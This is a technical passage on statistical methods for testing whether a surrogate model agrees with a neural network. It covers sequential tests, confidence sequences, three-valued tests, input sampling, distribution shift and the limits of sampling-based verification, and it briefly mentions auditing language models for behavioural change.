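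### Stopping when the interval looks good

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true p in 95% of samples, provided the tester fixes the number of draws in advance and computes the interval once. Each recomputation after more draws increases the chance that a bad surrogate passes.

Suppose a tester wants to claim that p is above 0.95. After every draw, the tester computes a lower 95% confidence limit for p, and stops as soon as the limit exceeds 0.95. The tester stops at draw 59 with no disagreements, at draw 93 with one, at draw 124 with two and at draw 153 with three. If p is exactly 0.95, the claim is false, but the probability that the tester has made it is 4.8% by draw 59, 7.5% by draw 93, 9.3% by draw 124 and 10.6% by draw 153.

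The probability keeps rising slowly towards 100%. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note the same effect for p-values, where someone who checks continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Continuous checking is still common. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) describe companies that continuously monitor online experiments with methods meant for a single look.

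### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest fix is to choose in advance when to check the results and to divide the allowed error among those checks. This works well with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities and so are much tighter than Hoeffding's bound when disagreements are rare. If γ is the error allowed on each side of the interval, then after n draws with d disagreements, the upper limit for the disagreement rate is the rate at which d or fewer disagreements would have probability γ. The lower limit is the rate at which d or more would have probability γ. With no disagreements, the upper limit is 1 − γ^(1/n).

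A tester who plans T looks and wants a total error of at most 5% can allow an error of 5%/T at each look. By the union bound, the probability that any of the limits is wrong is then at most 5%. If the surrogate never disagrees, supporting p > 0.95 takes 59 draws with one look, 104 with ten, 149 with 100 and 194 with 1,000, provided a look falls at that draw.

Each extra look widens the intervals only slightly, but the union bound still makes them wider than necessary. The intervals computed at draws 500 and 501 share 500 results, so when one is wrong, the other nearly always is too. The union bound adds their error probabilities as if they were never wrong together. The tester also cannot continue after the last planned look, because the whole error budget has been used up by then.

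### Intervals that allow any number of looks

A confidence sequence removes both restrictions. It is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain p at once with a stated probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from ordinary intervals in the position of the words "for every n". With C_n for the interval after n draws and γ for the total error, the two guarantees are

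- ordinary intervals: for every n, Pr[p is in C_n] ≥ 1 − γ
- confidence sequence: Pr[p is in C_n for every n] ≥ 1 − γ

Since the second guarantee covers all n together, the tester may stop for any reason, including how the results look.

Confidence sequences usually rest on Ville's inequality, which also justifies the error bounds of Wald's conservative SPRT. The inequality says that a gambler who starts with 1, makes fair bets and never goes into debt has a probability of at most γ of ever reaching 1/γ. To prove it, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/γ, and let x be the probability of getting there. The average final wealth is then at least x/γ. Because the bets are fair, that average is also at most 1, so x is at most γ.

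When p = p0, the SPRT's likelihood ratio is the wealth of such a gambler. When p is higher, the bets lose money on average, so the bound still holds. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-process, which means that it is never negative and that, if the hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops.

The tester can build an interval for p by testing every possible value at the same time. For each candidate value r, the tester computes a likelihood ratio with r in the denominator and drops r once the ratio reaches 1/γ. The remaining values form the interval. The ratio for the true p behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so the tester drops the true p with probability at most γ.

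This leaves open what to put in the numerator. Howard and colleagues explain that a single fixed alternative, as in the SPRT, gives intervals that never shrink to zero width, however many draws there are. The usual remedy is a mixture, which averages the numerator over all alternatives q between 0 and 1:

E_n(r) = [average over q of q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k)] / [r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k)],

where k is the number of agreements. An average of fair games is itself a fair game, so Ville's inequality still applies. A common choice gives each q a weight proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)). The calculation then reduces to a simple rule: before each draw, bet as if the agreement probability were (k + ½)/(n + 1), where n and k count the draws and agreements so far. The first bet assumes ½, and later ones follow the data.

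Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After 1,000 draws with 30 disagreements, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the agreement rate p runs from about 95.7% to 98.0%, while the confidence sequence runs from about 94.6% to 98.6%. Howard and colleagues found that a confidence sequence built with a well-chosen mixture stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

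### What a fixed alternative buys

The SPRT in the running example supports the claim p > 0.945 by using p = 0.955 as the alternative. A mixture test can support the same claim without a specified alternative. The table compares their average numbers of draws when β = 0.05. The mixture figures are approximate except in the first row.

| True p | SPRT with p0 = 0.955 | Mixture confidence sequence |
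|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 350 | 200 |
| 0.97 | 700 | 900 |
| 0.955 | 2,590 | 7,000 |

The SPRT is the better choice for borderline surrogates and the mixture for very good ones, with the two about equal near p = 0.975. If p is 0.955, the SPRT bets on the right value from the start, while the mixture loses a good deal before its bets approach that value. If the surrogate never disagrees with the network, the SPRT's bet on 0.955 is much too conservative, and the mixture wins more by moving its bets towards 1.

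A test with a fixed alternative does worst when the true p lies between p0 and p1. At p = 0.9475, the log-likelihood ratio for 0.955 against 0.945 falls on average, and the SPRT accepts only 18% of the time. The mixture test will eventually support the true claim that p > 0.945, but it takes about 150,000 draws.

### Tests that may answer "undecided"

The SPRT always ends by accepting or rejecting, even when p lies in the indifference region. Legay and Delahaye justify this by assuming that p is then so close to the target that the user does not care which result the test gives. Some users do care, especially if they want acceptance to show that p is above the target.

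*Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006) proposed a method that bounds the probability of error in all circumstances but sometimes reports that it is undecided. A tester can get this kind of guarantee by running two SPRTs on the same draws. One compares p = 0.95 with p = 0.96, and the other compares p = 0.94 with p = 0.95. The tester accepts if both tests accept, rejects if both reject, and otherwise reports "undecided". Acceptance supports p > 0.95 and rejection supports p < 0.95, each with an error probability of at most about 5%. If p is exactly 0.95, the result is "undecided" at least 90% of the time.

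Tests with three possible answers are also used for AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines the answers "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive" with confidence intervals and the SPRT. Stopping early is useful here partly because it saves money. At $5 to $15 per run, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### PROVERO's nested tests

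PROVERO, an older method for neural networks, always returns an answer, as the SPRT does, but uses a different procedure to reach it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses PROVERO to check how often a network changes its label when random noise is added to a given input. The method returns "yes" if this rate is at most a chosen threshold and "no" if it exceeds the threshold by more than a margin. For rates in between, there is no guarantee about which answer it returns.

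In one example from the PROVERO paper, the threshold is 10%, the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the permitted error is 1% and the true rate is 30%. Estimating the rate accurately enough to decide would take over 55 million samples with Chernoff bounds, which are similar to Hoeffding's, while PROVERO needs 4,246. PROVERO first tries easier comparisons, such as 15% against 25%. If the rate is clearly above 25%, it is also above 10%, and PROVERO can stop. Otherwise, it moves to a narrower comparison, closer to the threshold. Each comparison is a fixed-size test with its own samples and its own share of the error budget.

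If the true rate is 30%, an SPRT between 10% and 10.1% would take about 2,100 samples on average. A mixture confidence sequence would take only about 45, because 30% is far from 10% and the method doesn't fix 10.1% as the alternative. A tester could give the SPRT a wider margin, but would have to guess, before seeing any data, that the rate was far from the threshold.

### ProCerDCL's single test

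*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a problem very close to surrogate agreement. A deep-learning compiler translates a network into code that runs faster on particular hardware. The compiler may reorder additions, which changes the rounding, and occasionally the compiled network gives a different label. The compiled network is the surrogate, and the test runs it and the original on the same random inputs.

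With the default settings, the rule is

- accept if the upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate is at most 1%
- reject if the lower confidence limit is above 1.5%
- report "undecided" if neither has happened after 22,105 draws

The confidence limits come from either Clopper–Pearson intervals, with the error divided over all the looks, or a mixture confidence sequence. Each kind of wrong verdict has probability at most 1%, whatever the true rate. If the true rate is between 1% and 1.5%, both verdicts count as wrong, so the test must stay undecided at least 98% of the time. The limits would be equally valid without this band, and a tester could then reject as soon as the lower limit passed 1%.

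If the surrogate and the network never disagree and the tester checks the result after every draw, the confidence sequence accepts after 851 draws and the Clopper–Pearson version after 1,523. An SPRT that tests a disagreement rate of 1% against 1.5%, with error bounds of 1%, would accept after 908 draws, and would support only the weaker claim that the rate is below 1.5%. So the three-valued test need not be slower than the SPRT when agreement is very good.

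Li and colleagues ran the test with a stricter threshold of 0.1% disagreement on 21 combinations of network and image dataset. They used 20 images and two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT, for each combination, for a total of 840 tests. Each test drew random variations of a single image. After a median of 13,312 draws, 817 tests ended in acceptance, 4 ended in rejection and 19 were undecided. The rejections and undecided tests were mostly in combinations with disagreement rates near the threshold. An error bound of 1% per test would allow about eight wrong verdicts among the 840 tests, so some of the acceptances may be wrong.

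The actual error rates are probably much lower than the bound. In simulations with known disagreement rates, Li and colleagues saw no wrong verdicts in 10,000 runs outside the band and one wrong verdict in 2,000 runs inside it. The test always reached a verdict when the disagreement rate was at most half the acceptance threshold or at least twice the rejection threshold. It was undecided in 88% to 100% of runs when the rate was close to the thresholds.

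They also deliberately damaged a compiled network by changing the weights of one layer, then tested it on variations of 30 images. They counted a disagreement only if the original network gave the variation the same label as the unaltered image. The acceptance threshold was again 0.1%.

| Relative change in weights | Average disagreement rate | Accepted | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
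| none | 0.025% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.038% | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.059% | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10% | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 120% | 3.8% | 7 | 0 | 23 |

The number of cases in the "undecided" column rises as the damage approaches the threshold and falls once the damage is obvious. The column is useful because a test without this option would have spread those cases over the other two columns. A check on 1,000 ordinary test images barely detected the smaller faults, and the 20% change altered only one label.

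The test more easily found a real fault in one version of a TensorRT tool, which had replaced a smooth method of interpolating between pixels with a cruder one. It rejected the faulty version on all 30 images, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and accepted the corrected version on all 30. Li and colleagues concede that 1,000 ordinary test images would have had about a 99% chance of exposing this fault too.

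### How much faster than PROVERO?

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on the task for which Baluta and colleagues had designed PROVERO. The task is to find the largest amount of noise around an image at which a single network's label still rarely changes. A search tries one noise radius after another and runs a separate test at each. Over 50 images in each of four settings, PROVERO used an average of 349,000 to 509,000 draws per search. ProCerDCL used 96,000 to 143,000 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 83,000 to 130,000 with the confidence sequence. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL.

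The comparison is not quite like for like, because PROVERO had to return an answer at every radius. ProCerDCL gives a stronger guarantee but may stop at its cap without returning an answer, as it did in 43% of its searches. For a fairer measure of the saving, Li and colleagues also ran versions of ProCerDCL that had to return an answer, under PROVERO's weaker guarantee. PROVERO still used about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many draws as these versions.

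PROVERO needs many of its extra samples because it draws new ones for every comparison. Li and colleagues built a version of their method with nested comparisons, and it needed about twice as many samples when it didn't reuse them between comparisons. The single test does not need these comparisons.

In these searches, both methods allow a 1% chance of error at each radius. A search can try 22 to 32 radii, so confidence in the whole search falls to between 68% and 78%. Dividing the 1% among the radii restores 99% confidence but takes about 1.5 times as many draws.

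### Audits that can stop at any time

Ville's inequality can also be used to test claims that are not about a single agreement probability. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a language model has changed since an earlier evaluation. Each prompt is sent to the old and the new version, and both replies are scored, for instance for toxicity. The test then bets on how the next scores will differ, using a small neural network trained on the scores so far. It reports a change when the accumulated winnings reach 1/α. A tolerance ε reduces the winnings from each bet, so that small differences do not lead to a reported change.

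To evaluate the test, Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training from three models, saving each model at ten stages. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model almost 80% of the time. It needed only hundreds of samples to detect more strongly altered versions.

This test is a poor substitute for an agreement test, though. It compares the distributions of scores, and two models could have identical distributions without ever giving the same reply. Its null hypothesis is also "no meaningful change", so if the winnings stay low, the models may be alike or the test may not have run long enough, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

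Zhou and colleagues test for weak spots, which are groups that make up at least 5% of the inputs and have an average score below some limit. The test does not require independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the auditor may choose each new case based on earlier results. The likelihood ratio stays an e-process as long as every draw, given the earlier results, has a success probability at or above the limit. If the model has no weak spot, draws from any group of at least that size meet this condition.

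One version of the test bets on a fixed lower value, as the SPRT does. Another estimates the value from past results, and it generally found weak spots more often in the experiments. An auditor who already knew where the weak spot was could finish in 15 to 25 observations.

They also tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a minimum of 83%, some categories fail even though the average passes. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, so its results don't measure average agreement.

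A second e-process tests in the opposite direction and can declare that the model has passed. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully do this before the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance. A pass also means little if the auditor searches badly. In their simulations, auditors with a rigid sampling plan often passed models that had a weak spot.

### Matching the test to the need

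An interval can answer a threshold question as well as estimate p. According to Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, the tester only has to see which side of the interval the threshold lies on. The SPRT can answer the threshold question but does not estimate p. PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, offers the SPRT only for testing whether a probability is above or below a limit, and has three interval methods for estimation.

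If the budget is fixed and stopping early has no benefit, a single Clopper–Pearson interval at the end is the simplest option and the tightest of the interval methods here. A few planned looks at the data make sense when an early answer would save money. With either approach, the budget may run out before the test reaches an answer.

| What the tester needs | Suitable test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
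| A quick verdict between two levels of agreement | SPRT | No guarantee inside the indifference region, and no maximum length |
| An estimate of p at any moment | Confidence sequence | Intervals up to about twice as wide as ordinary ones |
| A capped budget | Clopper–Pearson interval at the end, or at a few planned looks | May end without a verdict, and the tester cannot extend it afterwards |
| No fixed alternative | Mixture confidence sequence, or a likelihood ratio with an estimated alternative | Slower than the SPRT when p is close to the value on which the SPRT bets |
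| Few wrong verdicts even on borderline surrogates | Three-valued test | Often undecided near the target |

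## How should the inputs be drawn?

The error bounds of the SPRT and most of its alternatives hold only if

- the tester draws each input independently of the others
- every draw comes from the same distribution D
- each model's output depends only on the current input, and not on earlier inputs or on others that the computer processes alongside it
- nobody used the test inputs to fit the surrogate
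- the tester chose D, the hypotheses, the error bounds and the stopping rule before sampling.

If one of these conditions fails, the test still returns a result, but α and β no longer bound its error rates. Even if they all hold, the result applies only to D.

### How the conditions fail

Consecutive records, such as video frames, are often similar. Suppose the inputs come in runs of ten near-copies, and the surrogate agrees with the network on either all ten or none. In the running example (θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005, α = β = 0.05), the 280 straight agreements needed to pass then provide only as much evidence as 28 independent ones. A surrogate with p = 0.945 should pass about 5% of the time, but it has a 20% chance of agreeing on all 28 runs and passing at that point, and it can still pass later if it disagrees on some. Drawing records at random from the whole collection solves this problem.

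Random order also helps when the inputs change over time. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of the first 10,000 requests in a log and on 90% of the next 10,000. Its overall p is 0.945, so it should usually fail the test. But a tester who reads the log from the beginning will almost certainly accept it before reaching the second half, after about 350 requests on average.

Keeping training inputs out of the test is not always enough, because near-copies of them can remain. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a neural network that replaces part of a physics simulation. All of its data came from one run, in which neighbouring states are very similar, so a random split put near-copies of the training states into the test set. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on this test set for one output. On a denser regime that the training data did not cover,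 its R² for changes in energy was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. Holding out whole runs would have been safer.

Changing the settings after seeing results can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on 5.5% of inputs in each of ten equally common classes. In 1,000 draws, the expected number of disagreements per class is 5.5, but the worst class will have about nine by chance. If the tester then decides that the surrogate was never meant for that class and leaves it out, the observed rate falls to about 5.1%, although the true rate in the other nine classes is still 5.5%.

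### Outputs that depend on other inputs

A recurrent network updates an internal state as it reads a sequence. If the tester does not reset this state between sequences, each output also depends on the previous sequence. An output can also depend on the other inputs processed with it, which is harder to notice. Computers usually process inputs in batches, and changing the batch size, like compiling the network, can alter the rounding and flip the label when two classes are nearly tied.

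Li and colleagues, whose three-valued test compares networks with their compiled versions, checked how often this happens. They ran about 100,000 inputs in batches of 256 across four combinations of network and dataset. Repeating a batch ten times, reordering it, or replacing half of it with other inputs never changed a decision. Running the inputs one at a time changed 4 of 25,088 decisions in one setting and 1 of 25,600 in another. Both settings used TensorRT, which selects its computing routines based on batch size.

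These rates, 0.016% and 0.004%, are negligible for a target of 95% with a margin of half a percentage point. But the higher rate alone would exceed a limit of one disagreement in 10,000 inputs. For limits that strict, the tester should use the same batch size as in actual use.

Language models are more of a problem because the tester often doesn't control the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the arithmetic for one request can depend on which other requests share the server. The same prompt can therefore produce different text even with fixed random seeds. Some servers use routines that give a request the same result in any batch, but these are slower. *CoRun* (2026) presents an alternative with less overhead, which pads batches to a fixed size while the model generates text.

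The test is still valid when outputs are random, as long as the randomness is independent for each query. The comparisons are then independent trials with the same probability p, which averages over both the inputs and the randomness in the outputs. The bounds fail when a common cause, such as an hour of heavy traffic, affects many comparisons together.

### What each distribution measures

| How the tester draws inputs | What acceptance is about | Main weakness |
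|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over a box | Agreement by volume | Most of the box may look nothing like real inputs |
| Random words with a stopping probability | Mostly short words | Long words and words that the network accepts may be rare |
| Random changes to a seed input | The surroundings of that seed | Other seeds may give very different results |
| Resampling from a stored dataset | That dataset only | The dataset may not represent other inputs |
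| Random draws from recorded use | Use like that in the records | Use may change |

A uniform draw from a box picks each feature independently and evenly between two limits. This can be sensible for a handful of physical measurements, but it works badly for images. A uniform draw of 784 pixels (28 by 28) looks like static, and its average brightness is between 45% and 55% of the maximum in all but about one in a million draws. A picture of a handwritten digit is mostly background, so the test would almost never draw anything like one. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) separately measures how well a copied model matches the original on inputs like the training data and on uniform inputs.

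For sequences, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* stops with a fixed probability s before each letter and otherwise adds a random one. A word w of n letters a1, ..., an then has probability

Pr[w] = q(a1) · ... · q(an) · (1 − s)^n · s,

where q(a) is the probability of choosing the letter a. The average length is 1/s − 1, or nine letters for s = 0.1.

The choice of s can determine whether the surrogate passes. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on every word of up to 30 letters and disagrees on every longer one. With s = 0.1, only 0.9^31 = 3.8% of words are longer than 30 letters, so p is 0.962 and the surrogate almost always passes in the running example. With s = 0.02, the average length is 49 letters and p falls to 0.47.

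A poor surrogate can also agree with the network on most random words. Suppose a network accepts only repetitions of "ab", including the empty word, and words of a's and b's are drawn with s = 0.1. A surrogate that accepts only the empty word agrees with this network on 97.5% of draws, because nonempty repetitions of "ab" are rare. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* cautions that the word distribution has to suit the network and the property being tested, and reports that plain random sampling worked poorly in its experiments.

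Testers often draw inputs uniformly from a ball around a seed input, which contains every input within a distance ε of the seed. In d dimensions, the share of the ball's volume within a fraction r of its radius is r^d. In two dimensions, 98% of draws therefore come from the inner 99% of the radius, but in 784 dimensions only 0.04% do. Almost all draws then lie close to the surface, so the test checks almost only changes of about size ε in random directions. A tester who also cares about smaller changes can draw the distance first and then a direction.

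A surrogate can therefore be accepted on a large ball but rejected on a smaller one inside it. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which failures occur only at distances between 1 and 2 from the seed. Half of the draws from within a radius of 2 fail, but only 5% of those from within a radius of 20 do.

Burger found a similar effect in an experiment with two features and normally distributed changes. Only 4.3% of draws fell close to the seed, the input the surrogate was meant to explain. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.109 for those draws and 0.054 over all draws, so an overall score would have understated the error near the seed by about half.

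Random changes can also create impossible inputs. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of census records, about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because a capital gain or loss became negative. If both start at zero, independent noise makes at least one negative 75% of the time. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no such violations.

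Results can vary greatly between seeds. In one case that Li and colleagues studied, a compiler fault changed how an image classifier processed parts of an image. Across 30 seed images, the disagreement rate near the seed ranged from 0% to 99%. Their test rejected the faulty version on 21 images, was inconclusive on six and accepted it on three, so someone who had checked only one of those three would have missed the fault.

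Resampling from a stored dataset with replacement satisfies the independence condition, but the verdict applies only to agreement on that dataset. Suppose the dataset is a random sample of 1,000 inputs from a wider population where p = 0.945. The surrogate's agreement on the dataset will typically differ from 0.945 by about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the margin δ in the running example. Drawing more times from the same 1,000 inputs cannot remove this error, so the tester needs new inputs from the wider population to make a claim about it.

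Recorded use is usually the most relevant source of inputs, but a surrogate that takes the network's place can change the inputs it receives. In a simulation, for example, each output affects the next state, so a small error can lead to states unlike any that were recorded. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* reports that a network with an R² of 0.98 per call ended the live simulation within two steps. A tester should run such a surrogate in the live system before relying on it.

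### What carries over to another distribution

Suppose a surrogate has passed a test under D, and someone wants to use it on inputs from another distribution Q. If no event is more than c times as probable under Q as under D, then

disagreement under Q ≤ c · disagreement under D.

If a change in the input distribution makes no event more than c times as likely, the disagreement rate can rise by at most a factor of c, because drawing an input on which the models disagree is an event. For example, if night-time requests rise from 30% to 60% of the total, and the distribution of requests within the day and within the night stays the same, then c = 2 and a disagreement rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%.

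A tester who knows c in advance can allow for it by dividing the disagreement threshold by c. If c = 2, a tester who wants to support the claim that disagreement is below 5% under Q has to support the claim that it is below 2.5% under D. At β = 0.05, the zero-disagreement test then needs 119 straight agreements instead of 59.

If Q includes inputs that never occur under D, no finite c exists. A weaker bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q give to any event:

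disagreement under Q ≤ disagreement under D + total variation distance.

Suppose 10% of the new inputs are of a kind that D never produces, and the rest follow D. The distance is 0.10, so under the bound a disagreement rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%. The true maximum is 10.9%, which occurs if the surrogate disagrees with the network on every input of the kind D never produces.

The total variation distance can be large even when the change is harmless. If every image becomes very slightly brighter, so that no new image exactly matches an old one, the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) makes the same criticism of a bound based on the closely related l1 distance. It proposes the discrepancy distance instead, which is the largest amount by which the disagreement between any two models in a chosen class can change from D to Q. This distance limits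 the increase in disagreement between the surrogate and the network if both belong to the class. However, a class broad enough to include the network may also include pairs of models that agree everywhere under D and nowhere under Q, in which case the new bound is no better.

Real shifts can be much milder than these worst cases. In Eshbaugh's house-price experiment, the surrogate's fit to the network held up in the richest tenth of areas, although its R² fell from about 0.65 to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. If draws from Q are available, a new test on them is more informative than any of these bounds.

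### Testing groups separately

Overall agreement averages the agreement within each group of inputs, weighted by how common each group is. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on half of the inputs in a group that makes up 2% of D, and agrees everywhere else. The overall disagreement rate is then 0.02 · 0.5 = 1%. In the running example, this surrogate passes after about 350 draws on average, about seven of them from the group. For a user whose inputs all belong to that group, c is 50 and the disagreement rate is 50%.

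A separate test on the group rejects the surrogate after about 31 draws on average, and a test on the other 98% of inputs accepts it after 280. Testing the two groups separately therefore takes slightly fewer draws than the single test, but only because the surrogate's disagreement with the network on the first group is so obvious. A good surrogate has to pass every test, so the number of draws it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

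How the tester divides the error bounds depends on the claim. If the claim is that every group passes, β can stay at 0.05, because the claim would be wrongly accepted only if every bad group passed its own test. But a good surrogate could be wrongly rejected in any of the ten tests, so the tester should divide α by ten. If the tester publishes a list of the groups that passed, any bad group could wrongly appear on it, so the tester should divide β.

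| Design | Draws if the models always agree | Average draws if p = p0 in every group |
|---|---|---|
| One overall test | 280 | 2,590 |
| Ten groups, α divided by ten | 2,850 | 28,800 |
| Ten groups, β divided by ten | 4,990 | 47,300 |

If the tester can't generate inputs from a rare group directly, they can draw from D and discard inputs outside the group. A group that makes up 2% of D then takes about 50 draws per usable input. This adds little computation if group membership is visible in the input, since the tester doesn't need to run either model on the discarded inputs.

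Separate tests also help when D changes. If p is above 0.945 in every group, it is above 0.945 for any mixture of the groups, so the tester does not need to know how common each group will be. This still assumes that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

Agreement can differ widely between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared surrogates with neural networks on four datasets. One network predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Among five racial groups, the lowest agreement between a decision tree and this network was 11.5 percentage points below the tree's average. For a surrogate that adds up a separate curve for each feature, the gap was 13.5 points. On the other three datasets, which had two groups each, the gap was at most 1.2 points.

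The group with the lowest agreement was not always the smallest, so checking only minorities is not enough. Training a decision tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small. Testing each combination separately also takes many draws. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and with α divided among them, even a perfect surrogate would need about 292,000 draws to pass every test.

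## Does acceptance say anything about the whole input space?

Acceptance supports the claim that the surrogate agrees with the network with probability above p1 on inputs drawn from D. It does not show that they agree on every input, however small α and β are. Evidence for universal agreement has to come from checking every input, analyzing the network's weights, or making an assumption about how smoothly the outputs change.

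### Two networks that sampling cannot tell apart

Suppose a surrogate S and a network N agree on every input. Let B be a set of inputs with probability μ under D, and let N′ be a network that gives the same labels as N outside B but always disagrees with S on B. Under D, S agrees with N with probability 1 and with N′ with probability 1 − μ.

Run the same test on both networks, using the same n random inputs.

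- Each draw misses B with probability 1 − μ.
- All n draws miss B with probability (1 − μ)^n, which is at least 1 − nμ.
- If they all miss, the two networks give identical outputs, so the test reaches the same verdict on both.

The probability of acceptance can therefore differ by at most nμ between the two networks. A test that accepts S at least 95% of the time against N, and at most 5% of the time against N′, must draw at least one input from B with probability at least 90%. This takes at least 2.3/μ draws, or 2.3 million if μ is one in a million. The table gives the probability that at least one draw lands in B.

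| Probability of B | 280 draws | 3,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8% | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.028% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

The column for 280 draws shows the running example (θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005, α = β = 0.05) with a surrogate that never disagrees. Even a single disagreement would hardly matter there, because it would add only about 20 draws before the test accepts.

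Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point about estimation. If an event is much rarer than 1/n, it will almost never appear in n samples, so we can't tell from the samples whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Choosing the inputs instead of drawing them at random does not help by itself. Suppose we divide the input space into a million cells of equal probability, and N′ differs from N in only one cell, picked at random. A tester who sees only outputs can find that cell only by querying an input in it, so the chance of finding it within n queries is at most n in a million, however the tester chooses them.

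The argument is about what a network could do. An ordinary trained network may have no such hidden set, but a test that uses only outputs cannot rule one out. Hong and colleagues therefore describe an accepted automaton as faithful under D, not as equivalent to the network.

### Counterexamples in accepted networks

Pham and colleagues built SOCRATES, a platform that uses the SPRT to test properties of single networks and can also search for counterexamples. They ran both methods on the same tasks, and their 2020 results show how often a network passes the SPRT despite a known counterexample.

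The search starts by turning the property into a loss, which measures how far an input is from violating the property. For example, if a violation requires output a to be larger than output b, the loss is max(0, b − a + k), where k is a tiny positive number such as 10^−9. If a violation requires several conditions at once, the search adds their losses. It then lowers the loss step by step using the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest change. An input with a loss of zero is a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, the property may still be false.

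The SPRT accepted the collision-avoidance example after 300 samples, one of which was a violation, but the search found a counterexample in less than a second. The two results are compatible, and Pham and colleagues note that accepting H0 does not verify the property.

The table groups the 2,494 tasks by type. The robustness tasks test whether an input keeps its label when every feature may change by up to 0.1. The fairness tasks test whether a person's label stays the same when only sensitive features such as age, race and gender change. The SPRT results are for θ = 0.99.

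| Property | Tasks | Search found a counterexample | SPRT rejected | Accepted despite a counterexample, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 171 | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| Robustness, handwritten digits | 1,378 | 472 | 21 | 451 |
| Robustness, small colour photos | 283 | 281 | 60 | 221 |
| Robustness, recurrent networks | 377 | 144 | 9 | 135 |
| Fairness | 285 | 77 | 102 | 0 |
| Total | 2,494 | 1,002 | 214 | 813 |

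The total of 1,002 is the sum of the published table, although the paper's text gives 992. Even if the search had found counterexamples in all 214 rejected tasks, at least 788 accepted tasks would still have one. Subtracting separately for each network raises this minimum to 813.

The SPRT barely distinguished two digit classifiers that differed greatly in how easily they could be attacked. The search found counterexamples in 91 of 95 tasks for an ordinary network, but in only 10 of 100 for a version trained to resist such attacks. The SPRT rejected three tasks for the first network and two for the second. Random changes to hundreds of pixels rarely combine in a way that flips a label, whereas the search uses the gradient to find such combinations.

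Among the fairness tasks, by contrast, the SPRT rejected at least 25 in which the search had found no counterexamples. Only a few features vary in these tasks, so counterexamples can make up a large share of the possible inputs, which makes them easy to find by random sampling. A tester who wants counterexamples should therefore use both methods.

The tester can use the same kind of search to look for disagreements between a network and a decision tree. A tree has no useful gradient, but each of its leaves covers a box-shaped region with a single label. The tester can search each box for an input that the network labels differently, so a tree with 100 leaves needs 100 searches. Unlike the SPRT, these searches need the network's gradients, which usually requires access to its weights.

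### When a small failure rate is enough

Many users don't need agreement on every input. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue this in *SimCert* for compressed networks, which are smaller copies that run on cheaper hardware. They call the requirement of agreement on every input "overly stringent" because a single bad input makes a copy fail, however rare that input is. The requirement also doesn't distinguish a copy that deviates too far from the original on 0.5% of inputs, which may still be usable, from one that does so on 10%.

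Some counterexamples are also inputs that no user will encounter. In one fairness task, the search changed a person's age code from 4 to 2.8769. Every feature in the original record is a whole number, so a real record may never contain that value.

The case for tolerating rare failures is strong if the inputs come from D and each failure costs about the same small amount, but it is weaker if some failures are very expensive. A disagreement that occurs once in a million inputs and costs $10 million adds $10 to the average cost per input. The SPRT counts every disagreement equally, regardless of its cost.

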